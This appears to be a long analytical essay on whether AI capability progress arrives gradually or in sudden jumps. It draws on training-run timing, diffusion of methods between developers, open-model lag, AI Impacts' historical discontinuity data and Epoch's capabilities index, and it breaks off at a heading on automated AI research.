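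In *GPT-4.5*, one of the people who built the model expects future gains in how much models learn from their data to come as "10% here, 20% there". Ten improvements of 15 per cent each multiply to a factor of four. If they all go into one run, the result is six months of progress at g = 15, and outsiders might conclude that the developer had made a breakthrough, although none of the ideas was large. The true factor would probably be lower because refinements to a model often overlap, so the developer has to test the whole combination as well as its parts.

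Greenblatt says that testing new ideas at small scale and doing large runs only periodically probably makes progress smoother, but can also make it jumpier in some ways. A breakthrough goes into the next large run along with many smaller improvements, so its discovery does not show up as a separate event. But the model that contains them all may be much better than the one before. If a developer completes a frontier run every six months, its best model stays the same for six months and then improves by six months' worth of progress at once. If five equally good developers follow this schedule and finish their runs at evenly spaced times, the best model overall improves about every five weeks, by about five weeks' worth of progress. This smoothing disappears if one developer is far ahead of the others.

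Release dates in 2025 and 2026 show both effects. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 was 0.56 points above GPT-4.5, about as much as the best models had been gaining in a full year. Comparing only these two models therefore shows a year of progress in six months, but it skips o3, a reasoning model, and starts from an unusual baseline, since GPT-4.5 "doesn't think before it responds", according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, thirteen months after GPT-5, with several intermediate versions in between.

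Users therefore rarely waited more than a few months for something better, even when the gap between major versions was long. But release dates are an imperfect guide to training runs, because a new version may come from a new frontier run or only from more post-training of an existing model. Improvements also don't always have to wait for the next run. OpenAI changed GPT-4.5 during training, and some of the changes helped more than its developers had expected.

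### Ideas that build up during a pause

A pause in large training runs would have the same effect as a longer wait between them. If every developer stopped frontier runs for a year but continued to do research and buy chips, effective compute could still grow 15-fold, with a factor of five from hardware and a factor of three from algorithms. The first frontier run after the pause would deliver twelve months of progress in one step. The best system would return to its old trend rather than rise above it, but people would have had no intermediate systems to learn from.

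A stricter pause would leave fewer unused ideas. Suppose it also limits experiments to GPT-2's compute. Barnett found that half of innovations were possible under such a limit. If those provide half the gain on a logarithmic scale, algorithms would improve by a factor of about 1.7 in the year. With fivefold growth in hardware, the step after the pause would equal nearly ten months of progress. If chip purchases also stopped, the step would be less than two and a half months. Most of the danger of a sudden catch-up therefore comes from hardware that developers accumulate during the pause, not from unused ideas.

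The return to the trend might also be slower than this arithmetic implies. Researchers would have tested the new ideas only on small models, and nobody would know how well a year's worth of them worked together. A careful developer would repeat the larger stages of testing first, which would put release at least 23 weeks away under the timetable, but a developer racing to make up for lost time might put all the ideas into one run. A pause of a few weeks would hardly matter for either developer, since it could hold back only a few weeks of progress.

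### Improvements that skip most of the stages

Developers can add some advances to a model they have already trained, without a new frontier run. These include better prompts, access to tools such as a web browser, and programs that split a job among several copies of the model. A pause in large training runs would not affect most of these advances.

The first systematic attempt to measure them was *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). They converted results from other papers into compute-equivalent gains. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much compute, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the techniques they examined had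 gains above 5, and many above 20.

| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as share of original training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| A program that plans, tries and corrects (LATS) | over 10 in programming | none | 80× |
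| Training on human preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

At g = 15, a gain of 20 equals 13 months of progress, and a developer could obtain that gain in days from a model it already has. The additional training usually cost less than 1 per cent of the original run, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, and 0.01 per cent of that is $5,000. The fourth premise holds easily for these methods.

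The first premise is a different matter, because most of the gains are narrow. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic but not with writing a novel. InstructGPT's enormous gain comes from comparing it with models not trained to follow instructions, and it disappears on many other tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, have little confidence in any single figure, and don't know how large the gain would be if the techniques were combined. Several of the techniques also use far more computation per answer, so a developer could not give every user the full benefit on the same hardware.

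Reasoning models are the best later evidence, because they improved results on a much wider range of tasks. Epoch AI estimated a roughly tenfold gain, with the extra training and longer thinking before answering each contributing a factor of about three. This split is based on a comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and assumes that the later one was the earlier one with reasoning training added. That training probably added less than 20 per cent to the original compute, but the later version produced 10 to 20 times as much text when it used extended thinking.

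Even this advance took OpenAI ten months to get from a prototype to the preview of o1. OpenAI can't have been waiting for a much larger cluster, since the method needed so little extra compute. Changes made after training can skip the medium and frontier runs, but researchers still have to find out which problems to train on, how to check the answers and whether the result is safe to release.

As developers spend more on post-training, it may also need to be tested in stages of increasing scale. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 because it expected better returns from post-training but could not readily scale post-training up to the size of the GPT-4.5 run at the time. Trying to do so on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have left it short of time and of compute for experiments. Trying new prompts and tools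 on the best available model still takes little compute, and outsiders can do it too. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers take precautions before a model's measured abilities reach a dangerous level, because someone may find a way to raise those abilities after testing.

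## How fast an advance spreads to competitors and users

After a developer builds a working model with a new method, other developers try to copy the method and users start to adopt the model. This spread is called diffusion. The capability of the best system can jump without it, but the developer keeps its lead for long only if rivals are slow to copy the method, and use jumps only if people adopt the model quickly.

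Evidence that rivals copy new methods within months is a good answer to the worry that a team with a big lump "might jump way ahead of the other teams", as Hanson puts it in a passage quoted in the entry on *Lumpiness*. It doesn't address the fear that the best system will become dangerous overnight, because copying would mean that several developers had such a system a few months later. Fast copying also makes a jump in use more likely, since competition lowers prices and gives more people access.

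The spread of a method can even cause a jump in the best system's capabilities. Suppose a small developer with a tenth of the leader's compute finds a method that makes compute ten times as effective. Its new model only matches the existing frontier. When the leader copies the method, the best system improves by about ten months of progress, assuming effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year (g = 15).

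### How other developers get a new method

A sufficiently detailed paper gives everyone the whole method at once, so it helps large developers as well as small ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the companies with the most compute still follow the academic literature and can copy anything published by rivals with less compute.

Researchers who change employers also take the method with them, along with details that papers tend to leave out, such as which variations failed. Researchers also pass on parts of it through gossip. They move in both directions between rich and poor developers, but the rich ones pay more. According to Epoch AI, a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

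Rivals can learn from a product that something is possible, but not necessarily how to do it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer succeeds, others know the goal is within reach and put more effort into it. This helps them because much research goes into ideas that fail. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But followers still have to experiment. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed most of the cost of research.

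Developers can copy some of a rival model's abilities, but little of the method behind them, by collecting many of its answers and training their own model to produce similar ones. This is usually called distillation. Smaller models trained this way do worse. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent.

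Distillation needs fairly little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation could make up for much of a tenfold compute disadvantage, but probably not all of it. The method mainly helps followers catch up, and a leader can obstruct it by keeping its best model private or choosing its customers.

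Rivals may also discover the same idea independently. They then have the whole method, and the first developer could not have prevented this through secrecy. Outsiders often can't tell independent discovery from copying, especially when several companies are already working on the same problem.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1.

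Other tests suggest that R1 was somewhat further behind. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, but says it had not fully caught up. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, an updated R1 from May 2025 scored 142.2. That was almost the same as the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. By May, OpenAI also had o3, which scored about 147.

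People disagree about which channel mattered most. David Sacks, Donald Trump's adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but gave no details (Fortune, 2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited DeepSeek's own ideas and the published work it built on (Entrepreneur, *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*).

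Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at Hugging Face, says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he can't be certain DeepSeek used no OpenAI outputs, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggest its recipe works without them. If so, DeepSeek had a working method of its own, whatever data it used. It had also published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning procedure behind R1, in February 2024, before o1 appeared. The four months therefore measure how quickly a well-prepared rival finished its own version, and a developer starting from nothing would probably have needed longer.

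The interval also depends on the starting point. OpenAI had a prototype in November 2023, fourteen months before R1, but for most of that time rivals had no product to study and no outputs to train on.

### How far open models lag behind

The most regular measurements of how advances spread concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each day in a period, Epoch AI finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model, and defines the lag as the time since that date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a similar comparison using a different index. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on cybersecurity tasks, as did a later study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

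| Comparison | Period or date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, general ability | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure is a low estimate of how far open models lag. Epoch AI counts a model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings of the test results. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the 14 points a year Epoch AI measured at the frontier. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, and closed developers don't always release their best systems.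 But a leading company's nearest rival is usually another closed developer, so the lag of open models may overstate how long the leader keeps its lead.

Some advances take longer to copy. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, five times as many as DeepSeek used for R1. These cases are consistent with the idea that rivals copy a method sooner when using it doesn't require a huge training run, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

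### Changes of leader

Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place on Epoch AI's index and held it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had previously led for 352 days. The longest lead since then was o1's, at 98 days.

These figures track individual models, and a model is often overtaken by another from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, held the lead for 96 days before the company's o1 overtook it. OpenAI was therefore ahead for more than six months after it introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI's scores and release dates imply that Google took the lead in March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 about three weeks later. OpenAI stayed ahead until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, and regained the lead in December. The seven-week median thus makes the leading developer's position look less secure than it was.

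But many of these leads were tiny. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored only 0.3 points above Gemini 3 Pro, which equals about a week of progress and is well within the margin of error. A developer can hold first place for months with a lead too small to matter much.

### A lag in results is not a lag in ideas

A developer that fully understands a new method may still be behind because it has less compute. With the same methods and a tenth of the leader's compute, it would be ten months behind at g = 15. A compute gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

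If a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute is only four to seven months behind, it must be getting two to four times as much out of each operation. That advantage could come from its own ideas, but also from distillation or from tuning its models for public tests.

A developer can also use extra compute to make up for worse methods. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later. GPT-5 scored 150 on the capabilities index and Grok 4 scored 147. If the estimates are right, xAI was less than three months behind in results but needed more than seven times as much compute.

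Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these causes. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They modelled each score using training compute, release period, developer and a remainder specific to each model. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the performance of the best model in the first period and 88 per cent in the last. The later of these two models used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the earlier one, while progress shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold.

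Developers did show lasting differences in how efficiently they used compute, mostly in small models. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, although some of that advantage may come from training on other models' outputs. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were about 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A difference in efficiency between two companies' models is therefore weak evidence that one company has ideas the other lacks.

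The results suggest that a developer can't stay at the frontier for long without a lot of compute. They are weaker evidence about brief leads from new ideas, because the statistical model gives each developer a single, constant level of efficiency. If a company made a discovery that put it ahead for four months, most of the effect would show up as unexplained variation.

### What happens to a tenfold lead

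Suppose two developers have equal hardware and equally good methods, and the effective compute of each grows 15-fold a year. One of them finds a method that multiplies its effective compute by ten, and releases a model that uses it. That developer is now ten months ahead, and would keep that lead if the rival never learned the method.

Now suppose the rival copies the method after four months. "Copies" could mean several things:

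- **Full copy:** the rival has a finished model with the whole gain by month four.
- **Late training:** it understands the method by month four but then needs a three-month training run.
- **Weak copy:** its first model, in month four, has only a fourfold gain, and it finds the rest at a steady pace by month twelve.

The table shows the leader's advantage in months of progress, just after any new model at that date.

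| Months after release | Best system above old trend | Lead, full copy | Lead, late training | Lead, weak copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all three cases, a second developer matches the best system within a year, which ends the lead but leaves the best system ten months ahead of its old trend.

To stay ten months ahead through new ideas alone, the leader would need another tenfold gain every time the rival caught up. Amodei says companies find gains that large only occasionally. Extra compute gives a longer-lasting advantage. If the leader also had ten times as much compute as the rival, its lead would start at 20 months, fall to ten, and stay there until the rival got more chips.

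#### Using a short lead to speed up research

A four-month lead might still be enough for a lasting advantage if the leader used its better model to speed up its research. Suppose algorithms normally improve threefold a year and the new model doubles the leader's pace. When the rival copied the original method four months later, the leader would still be ahead by a factor of about 1.44. To keep the full tenfold advantage that the original method gave it, the leader would have to do research about seven times as fast as usual throughout those four months.

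The rival's research would also speed up once it had a similar model, and it could copy the leader's newer ideas. A short lead therefore lasts only if the speed-up is very large, or if the leader can keep both its best model and its later discoveries from spreading. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the research benefit from running more of the best AI systems was perhaps noticeable but not decisive. It expected that to change within a few years, which could widen the gap between developers even if the difference in compute stayed the same. A four-month lead is therefore unlikely to last if AI systems only assist researchers, but it might last if they could do most of the research themselves.

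### From developers to users

An AI company can improve its service for existing users overnight by replacing the model behind it. People take longer to start using AI for new kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an April 2026 survey of more than 2,000 Americans in which only half of employed AI users used it for their jobs. Even with a better training method, an employer may still have to connect the model to its records, check the results and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

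A method can spread among developers long before it has much effect on the economy. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it received. They contrast R1 with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, open models from 2026 that can do many of the programming and other tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the contrast suggests that copying o1's method was much quicker than turning the copy into something businesses relied on.

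Access also spreads as models become able to run on cheaper hardware. Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year. AI use would therefore tend to grow over months as more people gained access and found new tasks for it. Use could rise much more sharply if a company upgraded a service that millions of people already used, and the new model was reliable enough for them to stop checking its work.

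## Jumps in past technologies and in recent AI progress

Besides debating each condition for a jump, people can look at how often technologies have jumped. AI Impacts spent about five years collecting historical cases, and Epoch AI's capabilities index is detailed enough to measure the same thing for recent AI systems.

### How AI Impacts counted jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, rather than choosing trends at random. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a cash bounty, and searched for images of abrupt-looking graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). They have not finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions.

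For each new record in a trend, the researchers decided whether progress up to then looked linear or exponential, and how far back that pattern went. They took the average rate over that stretch, worked out how many years of progress the new record represented, and subtracted the years since the previous record. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929 the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, which is about 130 years of progress at that rate, made in two years. Because the method subtracts the years since the previous record, it counts no jump when a field stands still for a century and then returns to its trend by making a century's progress in a day.

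The researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more across 20 of the 38 trends, including 39 jumps of at least a century. Many of the 88 were in trends so noisy or sparse that a surprising data point meant little. A jump counted as "robust" only if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. Twenty jumps met this standard, including 14 of a century or more, which came from ten events.

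| Event | Measure | Years of progress | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed |
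| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 | New design theory, very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 | New source of energy, huge investment |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 | Only a very fast missile can fly that far |
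| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | New class of materials |

The first nonstop transatlantic flight, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one of them could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were so fast that the first successful crew averaged about four times the record speed of a passenger liner. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimates that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, given enough range, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Grace also thinks an observer could have predicted the later jump in speed from missiles, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and any missile that could cross the ocean had to be very fast.

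### Nuclear weapons and computer chess

The largest of the robust jumps was in explosives. Over about a thousand years, people raised the power of explosives per unit weight from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. At a fourfold improvement every thousand years, this further gain of 2,250 times would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years. Other ways of drawing the trend give more than 3,000.

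AI Impacts points to the enormous gap between the energy in chemical and nuclear reactions as the reason for the jump in explosive power, rather than the more often cited fact that a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass of material. Spending could also explain the jump, since the project that built the bomb cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the project may have received so much money because of the energy gap. Nobody would have spent a little each year on a weapon that obviously needed a vast sum from the start.

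Computer chess had a much smaller jump. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play each other. The top program's rating had risen about 50 points a year since 1985, then suddenly jumped. AI Impacts first dated the jump to 2007 and estimated that it equaled a little over five years of progress at the previous rate. Its later analysis, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates the jump to 2008 and estimates its size at four years of progress.

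*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) found that a new version of the chess program Rybka took the lead just as the association that rated the programs moved to faster computers, a change that raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Rybka also jumped on two other rating lists whose hardware had not changed, so part of its jump came from the program rather than the hardware. If a four-year jump means 200 points above the trend, subtracting the 120 leaves 80, which is less than two years of progress.

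### Objections to the historical record

AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so its counts probably overstate how common they are. It found a robust jump of a century or more in 32 per cent of the trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and assumed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' tests, which gives 8 per cent. Its author suspects that even this is too high. But AI Impacts examined some trends over only short periods and may have missed jumps in them. After the research, Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had expected, partly because the team kept finding them where it wasn't looking.

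In an average year, a given trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large robust jump, or about 1 per cent in a decade, but these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends. The 1 per cent figure is the starting point for estimating whether AI will jump in the next ten years, while the 14 per cent figure is the starting point for estimating whether a jump will carry AI to a certain level, assuming it gets there eventually. Both figures are probably too high for technologies in general.

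The choice of measure matters even more. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, which was a huge improvement for short messages, but a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the earlier data better. Jumps were also concentrated in measures of single features, such as ship size or building height. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22.

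AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason for this pattern. When people care a lot about a measure, they search hard for ways to improve it and usually find many small ones. Explosive power per dollar is an example. Building one more early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT had cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920, both in 2014 dollars. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no sign of a jump. Still, a smooth trend in cost would have done little to reassure anyone worried that one aircraft could now destroy a city.

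It is also uncertain how well findings about bridges and ships apply to AI. AI Impacts examined only two AI trends, chess and recognizing objects in photographs. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning popular, was a few years ahead of the trend in earlier image recognition results, but those results covered only two years. Some people cite AlphaZero's mastery of several board games as a real jump. AI Impacts has not investigated this claim, and asks whether anyone had previously tried hard to make one program play many games.

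Measuring jumps in years also makes it hard to compare slow fields with fast ones. Before the pyramids, the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, so any ambitious building would have been centuries ahead of the trend. AI improves so quickly that a ten-year jump would be almost unimaginably large. The rarity of ten-year jumps in slower fields is therefore weak evidence about how often AI will jump by one or two years, and such a jump could be very important if systems were already close to human ability.

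### The step at the first reasoning models

Epoch's index grew out of the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The researchers chose the values that best fit all the known scores. They used a single scale mainly for simplicity, because methods for combining different tests were largely untried.

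According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, raised the best score by about 6 points in September 2024, and the full o1 raised it by another 6 that December. Each increase equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, or just under five months at the new one.

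AI Impacts' method would use the old rate, because the new one already includes these two steps. It would also subtract the time that had passed. The table extends the old trend from GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's best model in April 2024, which has a score of 128 in Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo*. Most of the other scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the last is from Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026).

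| Date | Model | Score | Old trend | Months ahead of old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128 | 128 | 0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 133.3 | 13 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 138.7 | 17 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154 | 140.7 | 20 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 147.3 | 30 |

By the end of 2024, the best model was a little over a year ahead of the old trend. A jump ten years ahead of that trend would have required 80 points, nearly twice the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

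If reasoning models had caused only a level shift, the lead would have stayed at 13 months. It more than doubled, so most of the change was in the growth rate. There may also have been a small step. Growth of 15 points a year from April 2024 would have reached 138 by December, and o1 was 4 points above that. GPT-6 Astra was still nearly 3 points above the same line in 2026. But Epoch AI's error range for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so a step of 3 or 4 points could easily be noise.

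Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined four measures of AI capability. For three of them, two separate straight lines predicted the data better than the other curves tested. One of the three was the length of task that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, where progress sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. The fourth measure did not show strong evidence of faster progress.

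The break in the index roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but it came five months before o1-preview. Its estimated date could easily be off by months because it was fitted to a handful of leading models, or something besides reasoning models may have contributed to the faster growth. The growth rate before the break is also uncertain, because Epoch AI has little confidence in its scores from before 2023. The faster growth may not last. Developers have been putting increasing effort into reinforcement learning, and if much of the recent gain comes from that expansion, growth could slow when they can no longer expand it so quickly. The index showed no such slowdown as of September 2026.

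A jump followed by faster growth would fit the historical pattern. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She describes the link between jumps and changes in growth rate as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who see a jump in AI should expect more fast progress soon, and should not assume that the trend will have time to catch up.

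### Why a single test can rise so steeply

Scores on a single test often rise much faster than the index, even when models improve steadily. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.5, the formula gives a score of about 2 per cent for a model at 142 on the index, 50 per cent for a model at 150, and 98 per cent for a model at 158. If the best model's index score rose by 15 points a year, its test score would barely change for years and then go from about 2 to 98 per cent in 13 months.

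ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a recent example. It consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. According to the foundation's reports, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent at first. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. This looks like a sudden leap on a graph.

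In the formula, steady progress multiplies the odds of success (the percentage scored divided by the percentage missed) by the same factor each month. On ARC-AGI-3, the odds rose about 86-fold in the four months to July and about fourfold in the next six weeks, which is roughly a tripling every month in both periods. Three scores can't establish a trend, and the first was so close to zero that a few lucky games could have changed it a lot, but the scores are consistent with fast, steady improvement. On the index, GPT-6 Astra scored only a point or so higher than it would have if scores had grown by 15 points a year since GPT-5.

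#### The effect of the test software

The ARC Prize Foundation reported scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for the same model on the same day. The model was connected to the games by different software, called a harness, for each score. The foundation uses its standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, for comparisons. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model has available as it works. In a long game, these features can affect which earlier moves and results the model can still use.

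Changing the harness multiplied the odds of success by almost 600, compared with about 330 for six months of new models. This comparison is rough because the odds depend on very few failures when the success rate is near 100 per cent. But a graph that went straight from 0.5 per cent to 99.9 per cent would combine the two effects and make progress in the models look much more abrupt than it was. Something similar happened in chess when new computers and a new program arrived together.

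The higher score is real, though, and it is relevant to what customers can do with GPT-6 Astra. A better harness can be an advance, but it is not evidence that training produced a sudden jump.

### Jumps that an average can hide

An index of many tests, by contrast, can hide a jump in one ability. If a model went from 2 to 98 per cent on one test out of 42 and stayed the same on the others, a plain average would rise by only 2.3 percentage points. Epoch's index is not a plain average, but it also reduces each model's results to a single number. If that one test measured the ability to design a dangerous virus, or to improve AI systems without help, people would want to know about the jump even if the index barely moved. If no test covered the ability, the index could miss the change entirely.

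A small change on the index can also have large consequences if it crosses a practical threshold. Aircraft needed a certain range before they could cross the Atlantic. For AI, the threshold may be the reliability needed to finish long jobs without being checked.

A related argument, which AI Impacts calls "uneven skills", is that a machine can fully replace a person only when it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will be far better than a person at some parts. A car that is safe enough to drive itself everywhere might be superhuman at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become much safer when these cars became common. AI Impacts answers that machines usually help people before they replace them. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars would not cause a jump in navigation. It accepts that this answer doesn't work for every skill. A system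 that only warned drivers about bicycles would provide some of the benefit early, but only if someone thought it worth selling.

It is therefore safer to follow both individual tests and the index. A leap on one test with no change in the index probably reflects a narrow gain, a steep part of the test's curve, or a change in the test software. But it could also be the first sign of an ability that matters more than everything else in the index combined, and the only way to find out is to examine what the system can now do.

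### Advances with no precedent in the data

AI's own record is too short to show that large jumps are rare. AI Impacts' chess data cover 34 years, its image-recognition data cover two, and Epoch's index covers nearly five. None contains a jump of ten or more years' progress. Even if we treat these as 41 independent years of evidence, they rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such jump in a decade would be about even. Evidence that the true rate is much lower has to come from other technologies.

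The data also come almost entirely from language models. Epoch's index therefore shows how improvements to language models have arrived, including one as important as reasoning, but not how a method unlike language models would arrive.

A thousand years of data on chemical explosives would not have helped anyone predict nuclear weapons. Physics did provide a warning, but most physicists began to think such weapons plausible only around 1939, six years before the first one exploded. Expert theory can also mislead people. Physicists had thought the leading theory of superconductors ruled out any that worked at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about that temperature, and a year later a similar material worked at more than 90 degrees.

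History is more informative about what happens after a jump. A new technology that leaps ahead on one measure is often poor on others. The first transatlantic cable failed after about a month, and it took eight years to get another one working. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. An unprecedented kind of AI might likewise leap ahead on one measure and still be too expensive or unreliable for most work. But the first nuclear weapons were also expensive, and the United States used them in war within a month of the first test.

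## How automated AI research would change the argument

People did the research behind every jump in the historical record, and AI progress is gradual largely because human work takes time. Researchers have to think of a method, find its faults and persuade a manager to give it chips. If AI systems took over this work, several obstacles to a sudden jump would shrink. Others would hardly change, because experiments would still need chips and long training runs would still take months.

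### Research work that AI systems could speed up

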